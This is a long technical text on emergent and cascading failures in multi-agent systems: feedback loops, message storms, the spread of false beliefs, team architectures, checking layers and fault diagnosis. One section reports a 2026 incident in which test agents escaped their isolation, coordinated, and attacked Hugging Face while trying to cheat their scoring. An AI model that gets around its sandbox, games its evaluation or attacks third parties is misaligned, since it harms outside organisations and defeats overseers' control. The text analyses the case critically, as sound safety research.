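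An emergent property is weak if someone can compute it from the behaviour of the parts, but only by simulating them. *Formalization of Weak Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (Szabo and Teo, 2015) mentions an example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. One starting pattern of five cells takes 1,103 steps to settle. The rules fit into a few lines, but the practical way to find the pattern's final state is to run it.

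With strong emergence, it is unclear whether anyone could compute the behaviour of the whole from the parts. The whole also acts back on the parts, which philosophers call downward causation. When a flock flies around an obstacle, each bird responds to its neighbours' movements.

Engineers need only the concept of weak emergence. Agents are programs, so someone who has their code, their starting states and the order of their messages can run the system and watch the behaviour appear. Agents built on language models may behave differently each time, but running the system many times gives a rough estimate of how often the behaviour occurs.

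Rushby also doubts that strong emergence is as mysterious as it sounds. Traffic jams look emergent in a simple model of drivers. If the model specifies that fast cars in heavy traffic can't overtake and have to brake, the jams follow from the drivers' behaviour.

### Why testing each agent alone finds nothing

Agents with very simple rules can fail to settle when they interact. Zamudio and Callaghan (2007), in *A Topologically-Driven Strategy to Prevent Instability in Rule-Based Autonomous Agents*, study this problem in rooms full of connected devices. Suppose, for illustration, that one agent turns a lamp on when a heater is on and off when it is off. A second agent runs the heater only while the lamp is off. If both update at the same moment, they go through the same four states for ever:

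| Step | Lamp | Heater |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On |
| 3 | On | On |
| 4 | On | Off |
| 5 | Off | Off |

When a tester holds the heater on, the lamp comes on and stays on, and when a tester holds the lamp on, the heater stays off, so both agents pass. However, no combination of lamp and heater states satisfies both rules. The owners could solve the problem by changing either rule, so it would be arbitrary to call one rule the bug.

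Szabo and Teo express the same idea with sets. They take all the states that the system can reach when its agents interact, and remove those that they can calculate from the agents' separate behaviour. They look for emergent properties among the remaining states, which tests of single agents can't reach. Most of these states may be harmless or even useful, and somebody still has to decide which are unwanted. The sets also grow very quickly with the number of agents, so Szabo and Teo narrow the search by measuring how much the agents interact. They tried this method on simulated flocks of birds.

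After an unforeseen state such as Ben's withdrawal, the designers can add the missing rule. In the wave of rescheduling, every assistant already has a reasonable rule for every request it receives.

The boundary between emergent behaviour and unforeseen states is less clear when engineers overlook something about the whole system. Rushby describes two ways a system can fail even though engineers have verified its components and their combination. They may have overlooked a requirement, perhaps because it means nothing for individual components. For example, "collision" is an important word for a self-driving car, but not for its brakes. They may also have overlooked an interaction. If they verify that A works with B and that A works with C, some behaviour of C may still disrupt the work of A and B. Rushby says this is why the American aviation authority certifies only complete aeroplanes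 and engines. Nobody foresaw either problem, so a strict reader could class both as unforeseen states. They have a separate class because no amount of work on one component alone would reveal them.

### The maelstrom

Hanson and Kephart (1999), in *Combatting Maelstroms in Networks of Communicating Agents*, studied agents that automatically send messages in response to other messages. They defined a maelstrom as a self-sustaining chain reaction in which one message triggers a rapidly growing number of others, soon disabling the network. They feared that modest improvements in agents could cause a maelstrom in ordinary e-mail.

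In their patent *Apparatus for preventing automatic generation of a chain reaction of messages*, Hanson and Kephart give the example of a user called Fred who exchanges jokes with friends. Fred tells his mail agent to forward any message with "Joke" in the subject line. Other people do the same, and one day a joke that Fred's agent has forwarded comes back to it through a chain of other agents. It forwards the joke again, and the cycle repeats endlessly. The example clearly passes Wagner's test, because the forwarding is safe as far as any single user knows, and nobody can see enough of the network to know that the chain forms a loop.

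The branching ratio, R, shows how close a system is to such a chain reaction. It is the average number of new messages that one message triggers. Suppose anyone who forwards a joke sends it to 20 people, and each recipient has a 4% chance of forwarding it. One message then triggers 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 new messages on average, these trigger 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 more, and so on. The expected total, including the original message, is

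total = 1 + R + R² + R³ + …

Multiplying both sides by R gives the same series without the initial 1, so R × total = total − 1. It follows that

total = 1 / (1 − R)

as long as R is below 1. With R = 0.8, the total is 5 messages. A joke that Fred sends to 20 people leads to 100 messages on average, counting his own 20.

| Chance that a recipient forwards | R | Expected total per original message |
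|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 4% | 0.8 | 5 |
| 4.9% | 0.98 | 50 |
| 6% | 1.2 | No finite limit |

At 6%, each generation of messages is on average a fifth larger than the one before. The first recipients may still all happen not to forward the joke. In this model, a joke sent to 20 people dies out about two times in three and otherwise keeps spreading. Because the rise is steep just below the threshold, a network can seem quiet shortly before messages start to multiply. If a few more people switch on forwarding, the chance that a recipient forwards the joke may go from 4% to 6%.

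The calculation treats every recipient as a new person who decides at random. In a real network, the same agents can receive the joke again and apply the same rule. If Fred and one friend forward every joke to each other, a joke will circulate between them forever, even if nobody else forwards anything and the average for the whole network is close to zero. A low R therefore does not rule out loops. Hanson and Kephart mention a version familiar to e-mail administrators, in which someone with two accounts sets each to forward to the other.

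Their remedy gives each agent a memory of the messages it has handled:

1. The agent converts each message to a standard form, for example by removing the header, punctuation, extra spaces and capital letters.
2. It picks out one or more strings of characters that are very unlikely to occur in any other message, and stores them as the message's signature. The method came from software for detecting computer viruses.
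3. When a message arrives, the agent looks for stored signatures in it.
4. If the match is close enough, the agent doesn't forward the message, or it asks its user first.

Fred's agent would then forward each joke once. The main advantage of this method is that the agent needs no information about the rest of the network. An identification number in the header would be simpler, but some agents can't write to the header, and others change messages before passing them on. The sender would also have to decide for everybody whether a changed message counted as new, whereas signatures let each recipient's agent decide. An agent might, for example, forward a familiar meeting notice again because somebody has added the word "rescheduled".

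The remedy stops endless repetition but not a large burst. If 10,000 agents each forward a joke once to 20 people, they still send 200,000 messages. The remedy also depends on recognising the message, and in the most general type of maelstrom that Hanson and Kephart describe, agents may transform messages in any way before sending them on. An agent built on a language model could easily do this by summarising each message in new words, so that the message might no longer contain any stored string.

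### The book about flies

Two agents are enough to create a runaway loop. In 2011 a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory wanted to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book from 1992. Eisen reports in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91.

Each of the two sellers of new copies was setting its price by the other's. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), the seller profnath charged 99.83% of bordeebook's price, while bordeebook charged 127% of profnath's. Gizmodo's *How a Book Accidentally Gets Priced at $23 Million on Amazon* quotes Eisen's more exact figure for bordeebook, 1.270589 times. Once both had updated their prices, each price was therefore

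0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

times what it had been, and it doubled about every three rounds. When profnath was asking $1,730,045.91, bordeebook's rule gave a price of about $2.2 million. Ten more rounds took that to the peak of $23,698,655.93, which the book reached on 18 April, when profnath noticed. If a copy had started at $50, it would have needed only about 44 rounds to reach the price that Eisen's colleague found.

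The product of the two factors plays the same role as R in the maelstrom. Prices grow without limit if it is above 1 and fall if it is below 1. If bordeebook had added 0.1% instead of 27%, the product would have been about 0.999, and both prices would have fallen slowly.

Each pricing rule makes sense alone. Undercutting a competitor slightly is an ordinary way to win sales. A seller might charge more because it has a better reputation, or because it has no copy and would have to buy the competitor's to fill an order. In a test where the competitor's price was fixed, each program would set one sensible price and keep it.

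It is more doubtful that the designs were free of error. Either seller could have stopped the loop by setting a maximum price in its program, without knowing the other's rule. The harm was also slight, since a buyer could still get a used copy for about $35. The case clearly illustrates the mechanism, but it is a weaker example of Wagner's class than Fred's jokes.

### Four kinds and their mechanisms

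In 2006 Mogul, in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, argued that such behaviour would become more common as software grew more complex and interconnected. He called for a catalogue of its kinds and causes, so that engineers could learn to recognise and predict it. Four of the kinds are particularly relevant to agents:

- In thrashing, the system spends most of its effort on managing its work instead of doing it. A computer whose programs need more memory than it has may do little except move data between memory and disk.
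- In oscillation, the system swings back and forth between states. Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam (2005), in *Handling emergent resource use oscillations*, studied swings that result from delayed information. If 100 agents choose the less busy of two servers from a report that is a minute old, they all choose the same one, and the next report sends them all to the other.
- In unwanted synchronisation, agents that ought to act at different times begin to act together. Routers, the machines that direct internet traffic, send each other regular updates. A router that receives an update while preparing its own may finish both before it resets its timer, so its next update can coincide with the other router's. Once many routers fall into step, their updates can overload the network.
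- In livelock, agents keep reacting to one another but make no progress. Two robots meet in a corridor, and both move left to let the other pass, then both move right. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) distinguishes this from deadlock, in which the agents are blocked and can't act at all.

These kinds of behaviour overlap, since the robots in the corridor also oscillate. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* uses "oscillation" only for a pattern that repeats, whereas a livelock need not repeat. It also describes a loop in which resolving one deadlock causes another, and resolving the second brings back the first.

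Safeguards can also cause unwanted emergent behaviour. To stop instability from spreading, route flap damping makes routers temporarily ignore a route that keeps appearing and disappearing. *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (Mao, Govindan and colleagues) found that damping can greatly delay the recovery of fairly stable routes. After one route disappears, routers may try several alternatives in succession, and their neighbours can misclassify this search as instability.

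Emergent behaviour sometimes continues after its trigger has gone. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) attributes such failures to feedback loops across components that each work correctly. Retries can create such a loop. Suppose a language-model service can answer 100 requests a second and normally receives 70. A brief surge fills its queue, so answers arrive after the agents' timeouts, and each agent resends its request once, the most that Potiron and colleagues allow. Even after the surge ends, the service receives 140 requests a second and stays overloaded, spending its time on requests that the agents have given up on. If the agents stopped retrying, the load would fall back to 70 and the queue would clear.

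### Groups of language-model agents

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested for group effects under controlled conditions in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025). They repeatedly drew pairs of agents from a population and had each agent choose a name from a list. The agents gained points if they chose the same name and lost points if they didn't. Each agent could see only its own recent rounds, but the whole population came to use one name. The populations also favoured some names over others, even when individual agents with no history showed no preference.

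Testing each agent separately would therefore have missed the group's bias. This is good evidence that such effects occur among language-model agents. It doesn't show that the effects are dangerous, because choosing a name in a game is harmless.

An incident in July 2026 caused harm, though it was not a controlled experiment. It happened while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside review, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other found a way to communicate through a shared software store. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within about five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

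Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were already looking for ways to cheat when they found each other. They then divided the work. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and some risked their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. METR concludes that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone. They seem to have carried out the attack mainly to find out how the automatic scoring worked.

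This fails Wagner's test in several ways. Breaking into a company's systems violates its rights, and METR describes agents that joined despite recognising that the attack was outside their task. At least one agent refused because it judged the activity malicious, according to an account of its reasoning quoted in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. The set-up was also faulty, with impossible tasks and barriers that did not isolate the agents. Wagner's "devil", which knowingly does damage, fits somewhat better, although damage does not seem to have been the aim.

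The organisation of the attack was nevertheless emergent in Szabo and Teo's sense. Testing one agent alone could have revealed an attempt to cheat, but not how hundreds of agents would divide the work. The incident therefore involved both misconduct by individual agents and an effect of their interaction. Stronger isolation would address the interaction but would not stop individual agents from trying to cheat.

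It is hard to tell how much the interaction contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but METR's analysis covers only those that used the message board, so it does not compare them with agents that worked alone. METR also had so much material that it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

### Whether "emergent" only means "found late"

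Sceptics regard emergent misbehaviour as a design error noticed late. Students who reviewed Mogul's article for a university course made this case. Gomez (2009), in *11/3 Reviews*, points out that ants and drivers act without knowing what the whole system is doing, while a software developer generally has an overview of it. On this view, an architect who fails to predict a system's behaviour has simply built a buggy system. Another student, James Tavares, considered many of Mogul's examples bad designs that should be fixed. He also expected the class of emergent misbehaviour to change over time, as programmers learned to avoid the mistakes of earlier generations.

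Rushby accepts much of this. He thinks such failures are probably just unexpected rather than emergent, and traces them all to ignorance of the requirements, of what the components can do or of how they interact. *An exploration-based taxonomy for emergent behavior analysis in simulations* (2007) likewise holds that people need to explain an emergent behaviour to tell valid results from errors in design or code.

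Tavares reports that Mogul warned against denying that a behaviour is emergent merely because one can explain it. Explaining a behaviour afterwards is different from predicting it. Anyone who knows both booksellers' rules can work out the result in one line of arithmetic, but each seller had written only one of them.

Gomez's argument depends on someone having designed the system as a whole. One organisation owns the meeting scheduler, so it could have limited how many meetings a single request may displace. The objection succeeds there, because omitting that limit can reasonably be called a design error even though each assistant follows its own design. The objection is much weaker for Fred's jokes, where many people wrote their rules independently and nobody designed the whole. The booksellers fall in between, because nobody designed the pair but either seller could have protected itself.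 The class is therefore most useful for systems whose agents belong to different owners.

Even in a system with a single owner, an engineer who labels a failure emergent knows to look beyond the individual agents. Rushby thinks it may be useful to treat these failures as different in kind when a system is complicated enough. Several of his proposed remedies concern the connections between components, including strict barriers against unintended interactions and monitors that compare each component's behaviour with the requirements of the whole system. Klein and colleagues propose giving agents selected false information to dampen oscillations, presumably so that they don't all respond to the same report in the same way. The group would then use the servers more evenly, although each agent would know less about them.

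Rushby also considers making components more autonomous so that they can adapt to unexpected events. He warns that this can make the whole system harder to design, because intelligent components may act against its goals. An assistant that learned to refuse all changes would protect its owner from the wave of rescheduling, but if every assistant did the same, nobody could arrange an urgent meeting.

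## How a local fault spreads from agent to agent

Every component worked in the wave of rescheduling, but more often one component fails and others spread the damage. A component's failure is an external fault for every component that depends on it, as when a false offer led to a double booking. Each dependent may absorb the fault, or it may fail too and pass a new fault to its own dependents.

Fedoruk and Deters mention the agents' social nature and the lack of central control in *Using dynamic proxy agent replicate groups to improve fault-tolerance in multi-agent systems*. Both features affect how a fault spreads. A function in an ordinary program usually has a few fixed callers, but an assistant in the scheduler may deal with any of a hundred others, and with different ones each hour, so nobody can list in advance whom its failure will affect. When an assistant does fail, each of the others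 sees only the late reply or odd offer it receives, and no component collects all the complaints, traces them to one agent and cuts it off.

### Four routes

A dead agent can do harm just by keeping others waiting. Suppose Ines's assistant crashes after Ben's and Carla's have offered it Tuesday at ten:

1. Ben's and Carla's assistants keep the hour blocked while they wait for an answer.
2. Dev's assistant asks Carla's for the same hour. Carla's can neither offer the hour nor rule it out, so it delays its reply.
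3. Dev's assistant waits for Carla's. Meanwhile, the other people Dev has invited keep hours blocked for his meeting.
4. Other initiators ask those people for the blocked hours, and wait too.

By lunchtime, the crash may be holding up people who have never had a meeting with Ines.

A fault spreads by load transfer when the remaining agents take over a failed agent's work and then fail under the extra load. Suppose ten agents share a stream of requests equally, each working at 92% of its capacity. If one crashes, the other nine must do the work of 9.2 fully occupied agents, or 102% of their capacity. Their queues grow until another agent runs out of memory, which raises the load to 115% for the remaining eight and, after the next failure, to 131% for seven. A group of *n* agents can absorb the loss of one only if each runs at no more than (*n* − 1)/*n* of its capacity, which is 90% for ten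 agents. Kumar and Cohen's broker teams survive crashes by transferring load in this way, so they need spare capacity.

Agents can keep working while they pass a false belief to one another. For example, Ines's assistant misreads a notice and tells Ben's assistant that the large meeting room is closed in November. Ben's assistant moves three meetings and gives the closure as the reason. A third assistant hears this from both and writes in a summary that two colleagues have confirmed the closure. The claim now appears to have two sources, although both go back to one misreading.

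False beliefs are also harder to notice than missing messages. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) injected faults into the messages between language-model agents and checked whether anything signalled the fault at once. When the fault removed part of a message's content, 76% of the resulting failures gave no immediate sign, whereas every failure gave one when the final evidence never arrived or came too late.

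The fourth route is shared state. If the assistants all consult one record of room closures and somebody enters the wrong month, every assistant that looks up the room gets the wrong date. No agent has sent another a false message, so a check on messages between agents would miss the error. Restarting an assistant doesn't help, because it reads the same record again.

### A branching ratio for false beliefs

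The branching ratio from the example of forwarded jokes also applies to false beliefs. Suppose an agent that believes a false claim sends it to *k* others. Checks catch a share *c* of these messages, and a recipient of an uncaught message adopts and repeats the claim with probability *p*. Each believer then produces on average

R = *k* × *p* × (1 − *c*)

new believers. With four recipients, an adoption probability of 0.5 and no checks, R is 2. The number of new believers doubles at each step, and after five steps there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 in all. If checks catch 60% of the false messages, R falls to 0.8 and the expected total, including the first agent, is five.

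Imperfect checks can therefore stop the growth, provided they catch more than 1 − 1/(*kp*) of the false messages, which is half of them in this example. A false claim is harder to contain when each message goes to more agents. With eight recipients instead of four, the checks would have to catch more than three quarters of the false messages.

The threshold is less reassuring for small teams. Many teams of language-model agents have about five members, so an expected total of five could be the whole team. In a chain where each agent passes its work to one successor, R cannot exceed 1, but if each successor adopts the claim with probability 0.9, the claim still survives three hand-offs 73% of the time.

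### Where the model breaks down

The formula treats each recipient as hearing the claim once. In practice, an agent may hear it from several colleagues, round after round. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, allow for this. In their model, β is the probability that a neighbour who holds the claim gets an agent to adopt it in a given round, and *s* is the probability that this neighbour holds it. An agent that doesn't yet hold the claim adopts it in that round with probability

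1 − (1 − β*s*₁)(1 − β*s*₂)(1 − β*s*₃)…

with one factor for each neighbour it listens to. If β is 0.5, one convinced neighbour succeeds half the time and three succeed 87.5% of the time. After two rounds with three convinced neighbours, the figure is 98%. The adoption probability therefore rises as the claim spreads, whereas *p* in the simple formula stays fixed. Agents in the model can also drop the claim, but when Xie and colleagues fitted it to real runs, they estimated the chance of this at no more than 2.5% per round.

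In an experiment with six common frameworks for building teams of agents, Xie and colleagues placed a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of the frameworks, every agent eventually adopted the notice, even in set-ups with a reviewer. This was a severe test, because language models tend to treat such instructions as authoritative. When the researchers instead inserted a bare false claim into an ordinary message, it usually reached the final product in at most 12% of runs, though with MetaGPT it did so in 47% of runs on one set of tasks.

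Averages, such as a single R for the whole team, also hide how much the spread of a false claim depends on where it starts. In two frameworks where a supervisor directs the workers, a false claim that began with the supervisor reached every agent. Claims that began with a worker had an infection rate of only 10% in one framework and 16% in the other.

Even the model of Xie and colleagues assumes that neighbours influence an agent independently. If three assistants copied the room closure from the same summary, their reports amount to one piece of evidence, and an agent that knew this would count them once. Shared sources can also make every agent wrong without any spread between them. If ten agents read the same mistaken web page, all ten would hold the false belief even if R were zero.

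*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem, "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of evaluating them independently.

The share of false claims that checks catch also varies. A check that catches 60% of false claims on average may catch all the easy ones and none of the difficult ones. The difficult claims then spread with R = 2, as if there were no check, and repeating the same check wouldn't help.

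### Whether the team's structure matters

Several experiments have tested how the arrangement of a team affects the spread of a fault. Their results seem contradictory at first, partly because the same terms refer to different arrangements in different experiments.

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), Huang, Zhou and colleagues put one faulty agent into each of six existing systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or altered its messages after it had written them. The tasks were writing code, solving arithmetic problems with hidden traps, translating sentences and judging texts.

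Introducing errors reduced performance by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, 10.5% in flat ones, where all agents talk to each other, and 23.7% in linear ones, where each agent passes its work to the next. This ranking was the same for both models and both ways of introducing errors. The sizes of the drops are less certain, because the paper's conclusion gives 12.1% and 9.2% for the hierarchical systems. The mix of tasks may also explain some of the difference, since one linear and one flat system ran only on code, by far the task most sensitive to errors, while both hierarchical systems ran on all four tasks.

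Zhou and colleagues found nearly the opposite order. They ran 100 tasks in three arrangements and damaged or withheld messages in transit. The flat arrangement completed 53.0% of its tasks under these faults, compared with 3.3% for the sequential one and 3.2% for the hierarchical one.

The two results are compatible because, in both studies, the arrangement that did best gave the deciding agent a second version of the information. According to Huang and colleagues, the top agent in their hierarchical systems receives several answers to the same sub-task, so it can compare a wrong answer with others. In the hierarchy of Zhou and colleagues, a supervisor delegates to one worker and depends on that worker's evidence. Their flat arrangement is a sequence with an added direct line from the worker to the agent that makes the final decision.

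The second version helps only if the fault hasn't reached it. The direct line in the experiment carried the worker's evidence from before the injected fault, so it could make up for a damaged message but not for a worker that was wrong. When Zhou and colleagues withheld a message earlier in the process, the arrangements differed by less than 0.7 percentage points. Their scoring was also strict for some tasks, and one run with the right final answer counted as a failure because required evidence was missing.

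*MAS-FIRE* covers a wider range of faults. Its 15 types include unworkable plans, made-up facts, lost memory, confused roles and floods of repeated messages. The framework injects them by changing prompts, rewriting agents' output or redirecting messages. Its robustness score is the share of tasks that a system solves without the fault and still solves with it.

Systems that send work back for correction handled many of these faults well. Table-Critic, in which a judge returns faulty answers for revision, still completed more than 89% of its tasks when the injected fault made a plan impossible to carry out. MetaGPT, which passes software work down a line of roles, completed between 44% and 56%. When the fault muddled the agents' roles, Table-Critic completed 79% to 91% and MetaGPT 24% to 32%.

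However, each system ran on its own benchmark. Table-Critic answered questions about tables and MetaGPT wrote code, so the gap may be partly due to the fragility of code that Huang and colleagues found. *MAS-FIRE* is therefore better evidence about which faults hurt a given system than about which structure is best.

MetaGPT did better when the fault removed important information from a message. It kept more than 90% of its tasks, because later agents could find the missing facts in a shared message pool. Camel, a pair of agents without such a pool, kept about 67%. A shared pool is therefore a good defence against lost information, although it can also spread a corrupted record to every agent.

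No structure helped much when the fault was in the task itself. When the user's instructions were contradictory or vague, MetaGPT kept at most 14% of its tasks and Table-Critic kept between 17% and 41%. No agent then has a correct version of the instructions to compare with.

### The factor of 17.2

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* that teams of independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a central coordinator. These figures are ratios, not counts of extra mistakes.

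Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, task set and architecture, giving each architecture the same tools, prompts and computing budget. In independent teams, the agents work separately and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In centralised teams, an orchestrator assigns and checks the work. In decentralised teams, the agents debate. Hybrid teams have both an orchestrator and direct contact between workers.

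| Architecture | Reported error amplification | Tasks solved | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 44.3 |

The single agent failed 53.4% of the tasks, so a team could fail at most 1.87 times as often. The independent teams failed 1.18 times as often, and the centralised teams failed about as often as the single agent. Kim and colleagues give an approximate range of 1.1 to 1.3 for this kind of ratio.

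The larger factors are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text that agents produced during a run. This measure is strange for the independent teams, because their agents exchange no messages and the same paper records no coordination failures for them. In the statistical model of performance, the factor was not a significant predictor by itself after controlling for efficiency and coordination overhead.

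*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a theoretical limit. If *n* agents each err independently with probability *p*, and one uncaught error spoils the result, the team fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is never more than *n* times *p*. The teams behind the table had at most four agents, so the ratio of a team's failure probability to a single agent's could not have reached 17.2. A coordinator that detects some errors lowers the ratio further.

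The better evidence for coordination is that agents left out necessary context in 8.3% of cases with an orchestrator and 24.1% when they had no contact with each other. But the centralised teams took almost four times as many turns as a single agent and, on average, solved about as many tasks. Central coordination raised the score by 81% in financial analysis, where agents could research separate questions in parallel, and lowered it by 50% in a planning game where each step depended on the last.

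### Stronger models can spread faults more faithfully

In MetaGPT, agents using a stronger model caught more of the made-up facts they received from other agents. The system still completed 45% of its tasks with GPT-5, compared with 23% with the weaker DeepSeek-V3, because GPT-5 checked what it received against the original task.

The result reversed when the fault was in an agent's instructions. *MAS-FIRE* instructed Table-Critic's judge to trust another agent unconditionally, then inserted errors into that agent's reasoning. The system still solved 6% of its tasks with GPT-5, which followed the harmful instruction, and 71% with DeepSeek-V3, which often ignored it and challenged the errors. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they rewrote an agent's instructions to make it err. Performance fell by 11.4 points with GPT-3.5 and 18.2 with GPT-4o, which followed the faulty instructions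 more reliably.

*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports more broadly that large models reach near-total consensus and correct almost no errors in a cascade, while small models stay more independent. It suggests that larger models give more persuasive reasons, so other agents defer to them. This fits the results on obedience but not the one on made-up facts, so the claim seems too strong as a general rule.

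The models in these tests are no longer the strongest, and a newer one might be better at questioning a suspicious instruction. Zhou and colleagues used more recent models and found that the choice of model made little difference to the damage from faulty messages. Better reasoning can do little to replace information that never arrives. Switching to the flat arrangement rescued 19% to 27% of failed runs, while switching the model rescued at most 4.5%.

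### Stopping the spread

Timeouts keep an agent from waiting indefinitely for one that has failed, at the risk of giving up on an agent that is only slow. If Ben's assistant holds an hour for ten minutes and then releases it, a failed initiator can't block his calendar all day. In a chain of requests, each agent also has to wait longer for a reply than the next agent in the chain does. If Dev's assistant gives Carla's 30 seconds to answer, and Carla's gives Ines's a minute, a slow reply from Ines's can lead Dev's to treat Carla's as failed when it is still waiting for Ines's.

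Limiting the work that agents accept protects them from overload when load transfers from a failed agent. The nine remaining agents, at 102% of capacity, could stay within their limit by refusing about 2% of requests. This would inconvenience a few users but keep the agents running.

Isolation goes further by preventing load from moving between groups of agents. If the ten agents form two separate groups of five, a crash in one group raises the load on its four remaining agents to 115%, while the other group stays at 92%. The crash can then bring down only half the system, but the agents in that half carry more load than they would in a common pool. Cutting off a single suspect agent limits the harm it can do, but the system loses that agent's work, even if the suspicion was mistaken and the agent was sound.

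Checking messages as they pass between agents can limit the spread of false beliefs. Huang and colleagues tested two such checks. The "Challenger" instructs each agent to question what it receives, and the "Inspector" is an extra agent that intercepts every message and corrects errors. In one linear coding team, a faulty agent reduced the share of problems solved from 76.2% to 43.3%. Adding the Inspector raised it to 74.4%, and using both methods raised it to 75.0%.

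Every check takes time and sometimes rejects correct work. If each check wrongly rejects 5% of correct messages, a process with ten hand-offs will have at least one false alarm in about 40% of runs. The message must then go back for revision, and if the checker keeps rejecting it, the process stalls.

Xie and colleagues built a checking layer that avoids endless revision. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones:

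1. It forwards a claim that follows from the record.
2. It returns a claim that contradicts the record to the sender, together with the conflicting evidence.
3. It verifies an unknown claim or forwards it with a warning, depending on how much the operator wants to spend.
4. After a fixed number of failed revisions, it leaves out the contradicted claims and sends the rest.

The layer kept the false claim out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. To save money, the operator can limit full verification to claims from influential agents such as supervisors. But the record needs protection because it is shared state. If a false claim enters it as confirmed, the layer will approve everything that follows from that claim and reject attempts to correct it.

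Staffan Hägg's *A Sentinel Approach to Fault Handling in Multi-Agent Systems* (1997) assigns fault handling to separate agents called sentinels. A sentinel guards a particular function or watches for particular bad states, and takes no part in the system's ordinary work. It builds a model of the other agents from their messages. When it finds a fault, it can switch the agents to another method, exclude the faulty agent or alert a person.

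In the scheduler, a sentinel could detect that twenty assistants were all waiting for Ines's assistant, test whether it was still running and instruct the others to release their hours. This restores some of the overview that a system without central control lacks. The sentinel has to receive enough of the traffic to do this, which adds messages and processing. Its designer also has to decide which states are bad, which is difficult when agents change their behaviour as they run.

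Any of these checkers can become a single point of failure. Suppose every message must pass through one inspector that is down 1% of the time. The designer can either let messages through unchecked during that time or hold them back, which stops the whole system. An inspector that is running but wrong can do more damage than an ordinary agent, because the others rely on its approval. Table-Critic's obedient judge approved the errors it was there to catch, and when Xie and colleagues gave supervisors a false claim, the supervisors passed it to the entire team.

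A second inspector helps with crashes, but it may make the same mistakes as the first if it is built on a similar model. Where possible, it is safer to check against something outside the models. One of the linear coding teams that Huang and colleagues tested ran its programs through a compiler, and injected syntax errors had almost no effect on the team. The compiler could not detect when a correctly written program solved the wrong problem.

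## Finding the cause of an observed failure

A check can stop a false message without showing why an agent sent it. To repair the system, someone has to trace the failure back to the fault, and very different faults can produce the same symptoms.

### One silence, five explanations

Suppose Ines's assistant has accepted Ben's offer of Tuesday at ten, and no confirmation ever arrives. Each of the five classes can explain this:

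- Program bug: Ben's assistant is repeating one step forever, like the GOAL agent that kept going to block 44.
- Unforeseen state: Ben has just said that he will be away, and his assistant has no rule for withdrawing an offer.
- Processor fault: the machine that runs Ben's assistant has crashed.
- Communication fault: the network has lost the acceptance or the confirmation.
- Unwanted emergent behaviour: the assistants are in a livelock. Ben's has to move a meeting with Dev to free the hour. Dev's then has to move another meeting with Ben, which lands on Tuesday at ten, and the round starts again.

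A timeout can't distinguish these cases. A developer with access to Ben's machine can do better, and there is a useful observation for each pair:

| Possible causes | What to observe |
|---|---|
| Crash or lost message | Whether the assistant's process is still running |
| Crash or missing rule | Whether the assistant still answers other requests |
| Crash or looping bug | Whether a fresh copy on a sound machine stalls on the same messages |
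| Crash or livelock | Whether the assistant is still sending messages about other meetings |
| Lost message or missing rule | Whether its log shows an acceptance received but no confirmation sent |
| Lost message or looping bug | Whether the assistant is idle or repeating a step |
| Lost message or livelock | Whether the calendars keep changing |
| Missing rule or looping bug | Whether the design says what the assistant should have done |
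| Missing rule or livelock | Whether the assistant has stopped work on the meeting or keeps moving others |
| Looping bug or livelock | Whether the repetition continues when a tester holds the other agents' replies fixed |

These observations are most useful when a failure has only one cause. A lost message can put an assistant into a state for which nobody wrote a rule, and the developer will then find signs of both a communication fault and an unforeseen state. Ines's developer has a harder task because most of the evidence is on somebody else's machine.

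The table also assumes that the developer already suspects Ben's assistant, but often it isn't clear which agent to examine. *Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Multi-Robot Systems* (2019), a survey, gives the example of two robots that agree to push a wide obstacle to the left. The right-hand robot should push faster, but both move at the same speed, so the obstacle goes straight ahead. Perhaps they never agreed on a speed, or the command to start came late. The left robot may have failed to recognise its partner, or the right one may have miscalculated.

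### Looking for agents that disagree

Model-based diagnosis compares a system's behaviour with the predictions of a model and searches for components whose failure would explain the difference. Engineers had used it on multi-agent systems to find faults inside single agents. Kalech's doctoral thesis, *Diagnosing Coordination Faults in Multi-Agent Systems* (2007), applied it to faults between agents, in which the agents come to disagree about an important part of their joint task.

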